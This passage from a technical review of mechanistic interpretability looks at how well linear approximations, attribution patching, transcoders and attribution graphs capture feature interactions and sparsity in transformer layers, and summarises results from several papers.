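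This is better evidence for joint linearity than a one-feature test, because the fit covers the combinations of features that occur in real text. But its error measure is weak for rare features. If a feature is active at one token in 1,000 with a coefficient of 1, a map that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of only 0.001 before any rescaling. So the linear map can have an error of 0.001 on a rare feature without predicting it well. The researchers called this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

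The fits are also correlational. The researchers found that features at the same token could also linearly predict many features of the attention output, even though attention combines information from other tokens. So a good linear fit can arise because features occur together, without showing how the layer computes one from another.

### Layers whose interactions are in the weights

For one kind of layer, we can read every cross term directly. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the nonlinearity on the gate, so each hidden neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input. As Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show, the score of an output feature is then a sum over pairs of input features:

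$$s=\sum_{j,k}B_{jk}\,z_jz_k$$

Here z contains the input coefficients, and B is a symmetric table that follows from the weights of the layer and the SAEs. Unlike the Jacobian, B is the same for every input. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}=2\sum_k B_{jk}z_k,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial z_j^2}=2B_{jj}$$

If B_jj is zero, the response to feature j alone is exactly linear. Its slope then depends only on which other features are present, and a large entry B_jk does not show up in the Jacobian at any token where feature k is absent.

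Pearce and colleagues found an example in a six-layer bilinear model trained on children's stories. One output feature, which makes positive words more likely, becomes active when a word like "not" occurs in a context that favours words like "bad". Its strongest interactions are between negation features and negative-sentiment features. The interactions of these features with themselves are negligible, so neither kind activates the output feature alone. Varying one feature at a time would therefore show a linear response, even though the layer computes something close to a logical AND.

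This calculation is still fairly simple. Two directions in the input, with weights of 0.62 and −0.66 in the table B, account for much of it. If n is the strength of negation and s the strength of negative sentiment, the two directions are roughly their sum and their difference, which gives

$$0.64\times\tfrac12\big[(n+s)^2-(n-s)^2\big]=1.28\,ns$$

This two-direction approximation had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's actual coefficient, and 0.76 at tokens where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they found that using two directions per feature gave correlations above 0.75 for most output features in three bilinear models, again at tokens where the feature was active.

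A few directions can still produce many edges, because each direction can mix many features. With 32 active features, the score can contain 528 terms, 496 for pairs and 32 for squares. We would have to count the large entries of B to know whether the interactions are sparse.

Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU layers in language modelling, but researchers usually want to understand existing models. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives the best linear and quadratic approximations to ordinary and gated layers for normally distributed inputs. For a single ReLU with a standard normal input, the best linear approximation explains 73 percent of the output's variance and the best quadratic explains 97 percent. Squares of inputs and products of pairs therefore account for most of what the linear approximation misses in this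 case. The paper tests the method on image classifiers and suggests applying it to transformers, but doesn't test it on them.

### How many features act together?

The argument about small steps has less force if real inputs vary along only a few features at a time. An SAE might activate 32 of 32,768 features, so the layer never has to handle most combinations. This is a good reply for someone who plans to edit one or two features, since changing two features adds only one cross term. It is weaker for a graph that should hold for all inputs, because most of the active features can change from one token to the next.

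*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how many features drive a neuron at once in a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. A crosscoder is like an SAE but uses one set of features for several layers. On average, the strongest feature supplied 30 percent of the summed absolute contributions to a neuron's input. Keeping only this feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 10 percent of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Training with a penalty on the weaker contributions raised this to 63 percent. So neurons usually combine several features, but how many depends partly on how we choose the features.

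Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of removing individual features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer, removed random combinations of them, and recorded the effect on the model's output. They used 256 combinations to estimate a separate effect for each feature, then added these effects to predict the results for another 128. When Mistral-7B had to choose the right verb form, the sums typically left only 2.2 percent of the variance unexplained. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.978, which rose to 0.996 when they included terms for pairs of features.

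These results favour joint linearity, but a fitted effect can differ from the derivative at a particular input. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, and each variable is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best additive fit, (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¼, explains two thirds of the variance, although the function is a pure interaction. The derivatives at x₁ = x₂ = 1 predict that setting both variables to 0 lowers the output by 2, but it falls by only 1. An additive fit can therefore perform well, because it averages over many combinations, even when the Jacobian at one input gives a poor estimate of the effect of changing several variables together.

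Ma and colleagues also replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that had the same sum and the same total squared length. The original features were more additive than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. For the verb task, the mixtures left 12 percent unexplained. This is evidence that small steps alone don't explain why SAE features look linear. But part of the difference may arise because one feature is much stronger than the rest. Removing a feature completely gives a single effect that includes the feature's own curvature. If the same feature is divided among several mixtures, that curvature appears as interactions between them.

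Results were much worse with many features than with one. When Ma and colleagues combined 16 steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, the directions' separate effects left 64 percent of the variance unexplained, and adding terms for interactions between pairs reduced this to 39 percent. Erramilli found that the need for pair terms also varies between tasks. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, a rescaled sum of separate effects explained 98.3 percent of the variance in new combinations, and pair terms brought no detectable improvement. In GPT-2 small, including an interaction between two groups of attention heads improved predictions on a name-completion task. These experiments all include later layers, so they do not isolate the MLP layer between two SAEs.

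A more decisive experiment would change several active features at the input of one MLP layer, by amounts that occur in real text, and compare the change in each output score with the Jacobian's prediction. It would record the scores before TopK selection, to separate the layer's curvature from the jumps that selection causes. If the error for 16 features is about 16 times the error for one, the cross terms mostly cancel. If it is closer to 256 times, they reinforce one another, and a straight-line response to changes in one feature would be poor evidence that the layer is linear.

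## How large is the error across a whole network?

Farnik and colleagues tested how linearly a single MLP layer responds. Researchers who want to know which parts of a model produce its answer need to know how changing a part affects the final output, and a change in an early layer passes through all the later layers first. How well the derivative predicts that effect depends on the task and the size of the change. It predicts the effect almost perfectly for single SAE features in GPT-2 and often poorly for attention heads.

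### Half the curvature plus a remainder

Let M be a score such as the log-probability of the correct next word. If we move an activation from a to a + δ in a straight line, with t as the fraction of the way covered, the linearization error is the accumulated change in slope along the way:

$$E=\int_0^1\big[\nabla M(a+t\delta)-\nabla M(a)\big]\cdot\delta\;dt$$

If the curvature is constant, the slope changes steadily by δᵀHδ in total, where H is the Hessian at a. The average slope then differs from the starting slope by half that amount. The curvature usually varies, so there is also a remainder Φ:

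$$E=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi,\qquad |\Phi|\le\frac{L_3\,\|\delta\|^3}{6}$$

L₃ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the line. If M = h³, raising h from 1 to 2 increases M by 7. The derivative accounts for 3 of this, the Hessian term for 3 and the remainder for 1. If h rises from 1 to only 1.1, the three parts are 0.3, 0.03 and 0.001.

Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from three points on each line and checked the bound on the remainder. The bound held for 82 percent of the combinations of attention head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest, which may explain the failures. The formula requires a smooth score, so it does not cover the jumps that TopK selection causes.

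### Early comparisons with exact effects

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed and colleagues compared the two kinds of patching on edges in a small attention-only model that completes Python documentation. The estimated effects explained only 27 percent of the variance in the exact effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

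The slope is weak evidence for this conclusion. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.52 if both sets of scores have the same spread. Noise alone could therefore produce the result. Better evidence comes from a few outlying edges, for which Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to its replacement. The score followed a concave curve, steep at first and then flatter, so its starting slope overestimated the total effect. These edges all started at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer.

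Despite these errors, the estimates can be useful for ranking edges. In two of three tasks, their ranking matched or outperformed a slower method based on exact replacements at recovering circuits that researchers had already mapped by hand.

Correlations can also be much lower. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between estimated and exact effects for the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, on a task where the model reads "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The paper repeats Neel Nanda's explanation that the vectors carrying information between layers are large and that layer normalization makes the response to changes in them nonlinear. Nanda's explanation adds that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small is difficult for the method because it works like an extension of the embeddings.

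Rezaei Jafari and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.956 by replacing the derivative with other coefficients. For a GELU neuron with input x, they use GELU(x)/x, the slope of the line from the origin to the point (x, GELU(x)). At x = −0.75 the derivative is almost 0, but this coefficient is 0.23, so an edge that scores near zero with the derivative can get a larger score. But they treat attention weights as constants, so a part that affects the answer only by changing where later heads attend would get a score of zero.

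### Errors in five model families

Zhang and Wang measured the error in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were to complete a sentence with the right name, to continue "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year, and to complete a factual statement. They swapped the names in the prompt for the name task and replaced one token with a random one for the other two. They estimated the effect of replacing each attention head's activation with its activation from the altered prompt.

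Their main measure is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects. If exact effects run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the estimates for those five heads are off by 0.2 on average, the error is 20 percent.

| Task | Models | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5 | 14.8% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 22.3% (Pythia-410M) |
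| Years | 4 | 7.4% (Gemma-2-2B) | 44.1% (GPT-2) |
| Facts | 5 | 41.6% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 68.7% (Pythia-410M) |

In every model tested on both names and facts, the error was at least twice as large for facts. The error did not clearly grow or shrink with model size. For facts, it was 53 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 61 percent in Gemma-2-9B, both lower than in the much smaller Pythia-410M.

The error also depends on which parts of the network we change. These were the median relative errors for typical parts of Pythia-410M, rather than the most influential ones:

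| What changes | Median error |
|---|---|
| Output of one attention head | 4.1% |
| One MLP neuron, before its nonlinearity | 35.2% |
| One MLP neuron, after its nonlinearity | 4.3% |
| The whole activation vector between two blocks | 45.4% |

The effects of single features are easier to predict. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, and the correlation between estimated and exact effects on the name task was at least 0.9996. The leading error grows with the square of the change, so it is small when a feature is only a small part of the activation vector, as is usually the case.

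This result supports graphs that connect single features to the model's output. But a few features with very large effects can produce a high correlation even if the estimates for weaker ones are poor. The experiment also used the model's own answer as the output, so no later SAE selected features. An edge between features in two layers also depends on that selection, and jumps in the selection caused most of the failures that Farnik and colleagues found.

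### How nearly linear layers add up

A network can respond nonlinearly even if each of its layers is nearly linear. For a layer g followed by a layer f, each with one input and one output, the second derivative of the combination is

$$(f\circ g)''=f''(g)\,(g')^2+f'(g)\,g''$$

The curvature of the later layer counts more when the earlier layer amplifies the change, because f″ has the square of g′ as a factor. The later layer in turn amplifies the curvature of the earlier one by its own slope. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* extends this to layers with many variables. If S is the largest slope of a layer and C limits its curvature, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that

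$$C_{f\circ g}\;\le\;C_g\,S_f+C_f\,S_g^2$$

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formula for longer chains, with one term per layer. Each term combines that layer's curvature with the Jacobians of the parts of the chain before and after it.

If a layer turns x into x + 0.002x², its exact response to an input change from 0 to 1 is 1.002. The prediction from the derivative at 0 is 1, so the error is 0.2 percent. After ten such layers, the exact response is 1.020 and the error is about 2 percent. The error grows much faster if each layer also amplifies its input. With layers that turn x into 1.5x + 0.003x², the error after one layer is still 0.2 percent, but after ten layers the exact response is 73.5 and the predicted response is 57.7, which is 22 percent too low. Amplification makes the changes reaching later layers larger, so the curvature of those layers adds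 more error.

This example is unfavourable because all the layers curve the same way. In a real network some curvatures cancel, and later layers can also shrink a change, as they do on activation plateaus. The bound from Entesari and colleagues assumes the worst case throughout, so it can be far above the true curvature. Zhang and Wang chose not to state a bound for a whole transformer because the factors can multiply with depth. They found that in GPT-2 the Hessian changes fastest for activations in the first layer, which have the most layers ahead of them, and slowest for those in the last. They found no such trend in Gemma-2-2B.

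### Does the error start at the part we change?

Zhang and Wang also asked whether a neuron's own activation function can explain the error. They compared the activation function's curvature with the curvature of the model's score with respect to the neuron's input. In three model families, the score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting for only the neuron's own curvature led to errors above 750 percent, which is worse than no correction. They conclude that the main source of error is the response of the later layers.

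For attention heads this conclusion is convincing, since a head's output enters the rest of the network without first passing through a nonlinearity of its own. For MLP neurons the comparison is less decisive. If a neuron turns its input z into h = φ(z), the curvature of the score is

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=\frac{d^2M}{dh^2}\,\varphi'(z)^2+\frac{dM}{dh}\,\varphi''(z)$$

The neuron's own curvature φ″ is multiplied by dM/dh, which is how strongly the score depends on the neuron's output. The local correction that failed, ½φ″(z)δ², leaves out this factor, which can be large or small and positive or negative. The correlation could therefore be weak even if the neuron's own curvature caused most of the error.

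The median errors suggest that the neuron's own nonlinearity often causes most of the error, and the later network only the smaller part. Replacing a neuron's value before its nonlinearity has the same actual effect as replacing it afterwards, so the later network undergoes the same change in both cases. But when the derivative is taken with respect to the value after the nonlinearity, the median error falls from 35 to 4 percent in Pythia-410M and from 35 to 6 percent in Pythia-2.8B.

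We therefore can't estimate the error from local curvature alone, but we can reduce it by patching neuron outputs, as Kramár and colleagues did.

### Wrong strengths and missing edges

An error in an edge's strength matters less for sparsity than an error that makes the edge disappear. If the exact effect is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 or 2, a cut-off of 0.1 keeps the edge in the graph. If the estimate is 0.05, the edge is lost, and the network looks sparser than it is. For a cut-off θ, this happens when

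$$|\text{estimated effect}|<\theta\le|\text{exact effect}|$$

The concave curves that Syed and colleagues found show errors of strength, because the derivative was too large. An average absolute error does not distinguish the two cases.

A cut-off can remove an important dependence, such as the one on head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11). This head detects repeated words, which helps in the name task because the name that occurs twice is not the answer. Zhang and Wang measured an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, 4.4 times too small, and ranked the head 27th. A cut-off between these two values would drop the head, as would keeping only the 20 heads with the largest estimates.

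Such a rule would have dropped only one of the 20 most influential heads, L4H11. Other tasks had more omissions. On the factual task, the five heads with the largest estimates included only 31 to 47 percent of the five with the largest exact effects, averaged over prompts in three models. Not all the omitted heads looked absent from the computation, because an overestimate for one head can push another out of the top five.

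Depending on the score, attribution patching can estimate zero effect for every edge. Syed and colleagues point out that it fails when the score is the KL divergence from the original predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is zero before any change and can't become negative, so the starting point is a minimum and every derivative is zero. The effect of a small change is then entirely in the Hessian term.

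To find unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the Hessian term by the derivative's estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}$$

A score of 0.1 means the leading error is about a tenth of the estimate. L4H11 has a score of 1.32. If the estimate is exactly zero, the score is treated as infinite, so the part still gets checked.

Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, about 16 percent of the estimates had an error above 50 percent. A score cut-off of 0.3 caught 89 percent of these bad estimates, but it flagged about 40 percent of all estimates, and only 36 percent of the flagged ones were bad. Across all cut-offs, the score separated bad estimates from good ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Leaving out the quarter of parts with the smallest changes or the smallest effects raised this above 0.97.

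Missing 2 of 16 bad estimates is more serious for a sparsity claim than checking 26 good ones unnecessarily. The score also depends on curvature at the starting point, so it fails where a function starts flat and bends only later. If the estimate is small but not zero and the curvature at the start is even smaller, the score is low regardless of how the function behaves further along.

### Following the slope along the way

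Integrated gradients, the path-averaging method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, can reduce this error. For a replacement that changes one activation, it becomes

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\int_0^1\nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla M(a+t_s\delta)\cdot\delta$$

We choose S points on the line, calculate the derivative at each one, multiply it by δ and average the results. With enough points, this average gives the exact effect of any smooth function, even one that is flat at the start.

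Zhang and Wang instead add the Hessian term to the ordinary estimate. The full Hessian would be far too large to compute, but they only need its product with δ. They calculate the gradient, multiply it by δ to get a single number, and differentiate that number to get Hδ. They then multiply Hδ by δ and halve the result to get the correction. This takes two backward passes instead of one.

One correction is accurate only if the curvature stays roughly constant. The multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps and recalculates the slope and the curvature at the start of each one:

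$$\hat\Delta=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\Big],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

Each step's remainder is at most 1/K³ of the original bound and there are K steps, so the bound on the total falls as 1/K².

The table compares the methods on the attention weight w = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between two attention scores. It covers two changes in d. Integrated gradients uses the gradient at the midpoint of each of five equal segments.

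| Method | Backward passes | d from −6 to 6 | d from 2 to −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at the start | 1 | 0.03 | −0.84 |
| One Hessian step | 2 | 0.21 | −3.40 |
| Five Hessian steps | 10 | 0.99 | −0.91 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 5 | 1.00 | −0.89 |
| Exact change | | 1.00 | −0.88 |

In the change from −6 to 6, one Hessian step recovers only a fifth of the effect because the curvature at the flat end is small, like the derivative. In the change from 2 to −6, the derivative alone is nearly right, but adding one Hessian step predicts that the weight falls by more than 1, which is impossible. The step extends the downward curve at d = 2 across the whole change, although the function flattens out further along.

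Zhang and Wang found the same problem in Pythia-410M on the name task. One Hessian step raised the top-five error from 22.3 to 47.5 percent, while five steps lowered it to 18.0 percent. This was the only one of 14 combinations of model and task where a single step increased the error. For Gemma-2-2B on the year task, one step reduced the error from 7.4 to 0.6 percent. For GPT-2 on the name task, one step raised the estimate for L4H11 from 0.174 to 0.404, about half the true value, and moved the head from 27th place to 12th.

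With enough points, integrated gradients should reproduce the exact effect, but adding points did not always reduce the error much. For Pythia-410M on the factual task, using 10 points only reduced the error from 68.7 to 63.9 percent. On the name task in the same model, the error was 17.3 percent with 10 points and 18.5 percent with 35. The score may change abruptly between the sampled points, or the two methods may measure slightly different effects, in which case part of the reported 69 percent would not be linearization error. The evidence is clearer for GPT-2 on the name task, where five Hessian steps reduced the error from 18.1 to 3.0 percent, so curvature explains most of that error.

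### When measuring is faster than correcting

These corrections help find the source of an error, but they are often a slow way to remove it. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head, while integrated gradients with ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes per head. For the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that a whole task would take about 25 days on one GPU.

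We can save time by moving all heads along their paths together, or by calculating one Hessian product for all heads at once, but the results then include interactions between heads. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B on the name task, a typical head's combined interactions with the other 1,151 heads were 77 times as large as its own curvature. A derivative that predicts each head's separate effect well can therefore be far off when many heads change together.

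Zhang and colleagues also timed the methods. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, exact patching of all 14,336 neurons took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task. Correcting only 256 of these neurons, with five Hessian steps per neuron, took about 169 seconds. These times depend on hardware and software, and exact patching has the advantage of running many replacements in one batch.

Their own method, published in October 2026, uses a few exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates. It relies on the fact that errors are not random. On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons have the same sign, so one adjustment can improve many estimates. For each layer they make 256 exact measurements in the following way:

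1. They sort the neurons by the size of the estimated effect, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure 64 neurons drawn evenly from these groups.
2. They take the median error of this sample and add it to every estimate that they don't measure.
3. They use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

In Gemma-2-9B, adjusting the estimates using the median error from a representative sample of neurons made the average error 17 to 26 percent lower than spending the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the median came from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the adjustment made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

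The ordinary estimates were already good in this experiment because changing a single neuron, like changing a single SAE feature, is a small step. Their total absolute error was only 1.4 to 1.8 percent of the total effect, and the method lowered it to 0.7 to 1.2 percent.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. In a test on GPT-2, four parts of the model accounted for 80 percent of the total error. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured some attention heads on 50 prompts and used each head's average error to correct the estimate of its average effect on 100 new prompts. On the factual task, the correction reduced the error by 75 percent in one Qwen model and 79 percent in another. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 percent. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical.

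The shared adjustment has a more basic limitation for judging sparsity. It adds the same number to every unmeasured neuron, so it can't show which of them have large effects despite small estimates. A neuron with an estimate near zero is measured exactly only if it happens to be in the sample of 64, which has a chance of about 0.4 percent. Neurons with large effects but small estimates seem to be rare in Gemma-2-9B, at least among the most important neurons, because the 256 measurements recovered nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest exact effects, with or without the adjustment.

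## Do the same few edges serve every input?

Even a graph of exact effects, with no linearization error, can be correct for one prompt and wrong for the next, so it does not show that a layer is sparse across all inputs.

### A selector with 1,000 inputs

Consider a function with 1,000 data inputs and a whole number s between 1 and 1,000:

$$f(s,x_1,\dots,x_{1000})=x_s$$

Suppose a function takes 1,000 data inputs and an integer s, and outputs x_s. If s is 7, the output equals x₇, so the derivative with respect to x₇ is 1 and the other 999 data derivatives are 0. These zeros hold over any range, because changing the other data inputs doesn't affect the output while s stays at 7. The graph at this input therefore has one data edge, and it is exact. If s changes to 8, the graph still has one data edge, but it comes from x₈ instead of x₇. A fixed graph for all values of s needs all 1,000 data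 edges and an edge from s.

The function is easy to understand even though it is not globally sparse. A programmer would write it as x[s], and the code would be the same length for a million inputs. It is simple because all the data edges do the same thing and one variable, s, determines which one is used.

Counting edges does not distinguish this function from a complicated one. Suppose the output is hₛ(xₛ), where h₁ to h₁₀₀₀ are unrelated functions. The edges are the same as before, but a full description now has to include all 1,000 functions. The average of 1,000 numbers has 1,000 edges at every input, but it takes only one line to describe. So a dense union of edges over all inputs shows that no short list of edges covers every input, but the mechanism may still be intelligible. To explain it, we need the rule that determines which edge is in use.

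The Jacobian may not contain that rule, because s is a whole number and the output has no derivative with respect to it. A network might instead represent s with 1,000 gates, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and compute the sum of the products gᵢxᵢ. The derivative with respect to gate i is xᵢ, so the Jacobian has up to 1,000 more large entries. The same function can therefore have one local edge or about a thousand, depending on whether we hold the gates fixed.

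Finding all the edges by sampling is also hard. If every value of s is equally likely, 1,000 random inputs reveal about 632 of the 1,000 data edges on average. But if s equals 1 for 99 percent of inputs, a graph with a single data edge gives the right output at least 99 percent of the time. Anyone who tests a fixed graph therefore has to say which inputs it should cover and how much error is acceptable.

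### How much do edges vary between tokens?

Between two SAEs, the set of edges changes from token to token because different features are active. Farnik and colleagues also measured how much an edge's strength changes, by calculating the mean and standard deviation of the Jacobian entry's size for each pair of features. The table gives the medians across pairs.

| Model and layer | Mean size | Standard deviation | Ratio | Times the pair occurred |
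|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0018 | 20% | 3 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0009 | 19% | 2 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 29% | 6 |

The entry for a typical pair thus varies by roughly 20 to 30 percent of its mean size. This estimate is rough because it is one median divided by another. The modest variation is plausible, since only the neurons' slopes depend on the input. In a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70m, most entries also correlated only weakly, around 0.1, with the coefficients of the two features.

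However, the typical pair occurred only two to six times in the sample, and a standard deviation calculated from so few observations is often too low. If the entries are normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from two observations is less than about two thirds of the true value half the time. The 19 percent for Pythia-160m could therefore correspond to a true variation of about 29 percent. A few very common pairs raised the average number of occurrences to between 63 and 179, but the medians mostly describe rare pairs. Common pairs may vary more because they appear in more kinds of text.

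Even perfectly stable edges would not be enough to give us one small graph for every input. In the selector, every data edge has a strength of 1 whenever it is in use, so its variation by this measure is zero, but each value of s uses a different edge.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Transcoders, wide layers trained to imitate an MLP layer, split each edge into a part that is the same for every input and a part that changes with the input. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines its score, and a decoder vector d, which the feature multiplies by its coefficient a and adds to the output.

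The activation vector that passes through a transformer is a running sum, to which each layer adds its output. A feature s in one layer therefore contributes the following amount to the score of a feature t in a later layer:

$$a_s\,(e_t\cdot d_s)$$

The product in brackets, called a virtual weight, is the same for every input. If it is 0.3 and feature s has a coefficient of 5, the contribution is 1.5, and it falls to 0 when feature s is inactive. An edge between the two SAEs of a JSAE pair has no constant part, because it runs through the MLP's neurons, whose slopes depend on the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so the remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that a feature's score must pass.

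In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined SAEs and transcoders in this way. The resulting graph is strictly linear for the MLP layers and for what attention heads copy, so they can calculate effects there without a linear approximation.

Attention adds another quantity that depends on the input. If head h copies information from the token of feature s to the token of feature t, it multiplies that information by its attention weight α. Leaving out normalization and paths through several heads, the edge is

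$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\Big(e_t^{\top}d_s+\sum_h\alpha_h\,e_t^{\top}W_h\,d_s\Big)$$

The first term applies only when both features are at the same token. The matrix W contains the head's fixed weights, but the coefficient and the attention weights have to come from a particular prompt.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used such edges in *Circuit Tracing* to build *attribution graphs*, each of which describes how a model produced one output on one prompt. Their transcoder features can write to all later MLP layers instead of only one. For each prompt, they froze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values on that prompt, and added back whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The frozen model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and each feature's score is the sum of its incoming edges (plus a constant).

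Freezing attention is like fixing s in the selector. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph connects this prediction directly to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably found that word by attending to what followed "Aunt" before. This is the interesting step, but the graph leaves it out because the attention weights are held fixed.

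The frozen model is also only a local approximation of the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges further away. They changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

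About a hundred features are active at each token, and the complete graph for one short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine tenths of the nodes, which often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The小 smaller graph loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most probable part of the predictions. Neither result shows that the same nodes would be enough for other prompts.

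One reason graphs differ between prompts is that features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They often group similar features by hand, which can make two graphs look more alike, but the result then depends on which features the researcher considers similar.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

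Virtual weights don't depend on the prompt, so a table of them could in principle serve as a global graph. The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features read from and write to an activation vector with far fewer entries, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Almost every pair of features therefore has a nonzero virtual weight, and some of these weights are large even though the two features are never active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

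They therefore rescaled each virtual weight V by how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

Many more of the top connections then made sense. But the new ranking depends heavily on which features occur together, so some extremely small virtual weights rank near the top. It also handles inhibition badly. If feature s always prevents feature t from activating, the two are never active together, so their edge gets a value of zero however strong the inhibition is.

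Connections were easier to interpret when Ameisen and colleagues limited the kinds of input. For the 10,000 additions of two numbers between 0 and 99, they kept only the features active on at least 10 of the prompts, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed into features for sums ending in 5. Outside such narrow domains, they mostly found the global connections hard to understand.

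In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to obtain a sparse graph by deleting the interference in a one-layer transformer. The transformer's 2.9 million parameters correspond to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

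The researchers estimated each weight's average effect on the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens, and removed the weights with the smallest effects first. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, was about 3.3 at the end of training.

| Virtual weights kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

Most of the global edges are therefore nearly useless, but 15 percent of 331 million is still about 50 million edges for a one-layer model. A better ranking would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent made the predictions better on average. But Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 percent of the weights would preserve 90 percent of the benefit. They made this estimate by adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once could have a different effect.

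Turner and colleagues suspect that the graph is dense because of the variables they chose. The same computation can be dense in one set of variables and sparse in another. Suppose each of 100 adjectives makes each of 100 nouns more likely. A graph that connects the words directly needs 10,000 edges, but a graph with an intermediate feature for "adjective" needs only 200, with 100 going into the feature and 100 coming out.

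### One fixed set of inputs for each neuron

A direct test of global sparsity is to choose a small set of edges in advance, disable all the others, and run the model on new text. Knittel and Pfister (2026) did this for the MLP neurons of four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*. They used the models' own neurons, so they didn't need to train SAEs or transcoders.

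A neuron's input is a sum of contributions from earlier neurons and attention outputs, divided by a normalization factor. Knittel and Pfister rank these sources by how much their contributions vary across tokens:

$$R_{s\to i}=(w_i\cdot u_s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c_s)$$

Here w contains the neuron's input weights, u is the direction in which the source writes, and c is the source's activation after normalization. If the contributions are independent, dividing R by their total variance gives the Sobol' total index from sensitivity analysis.

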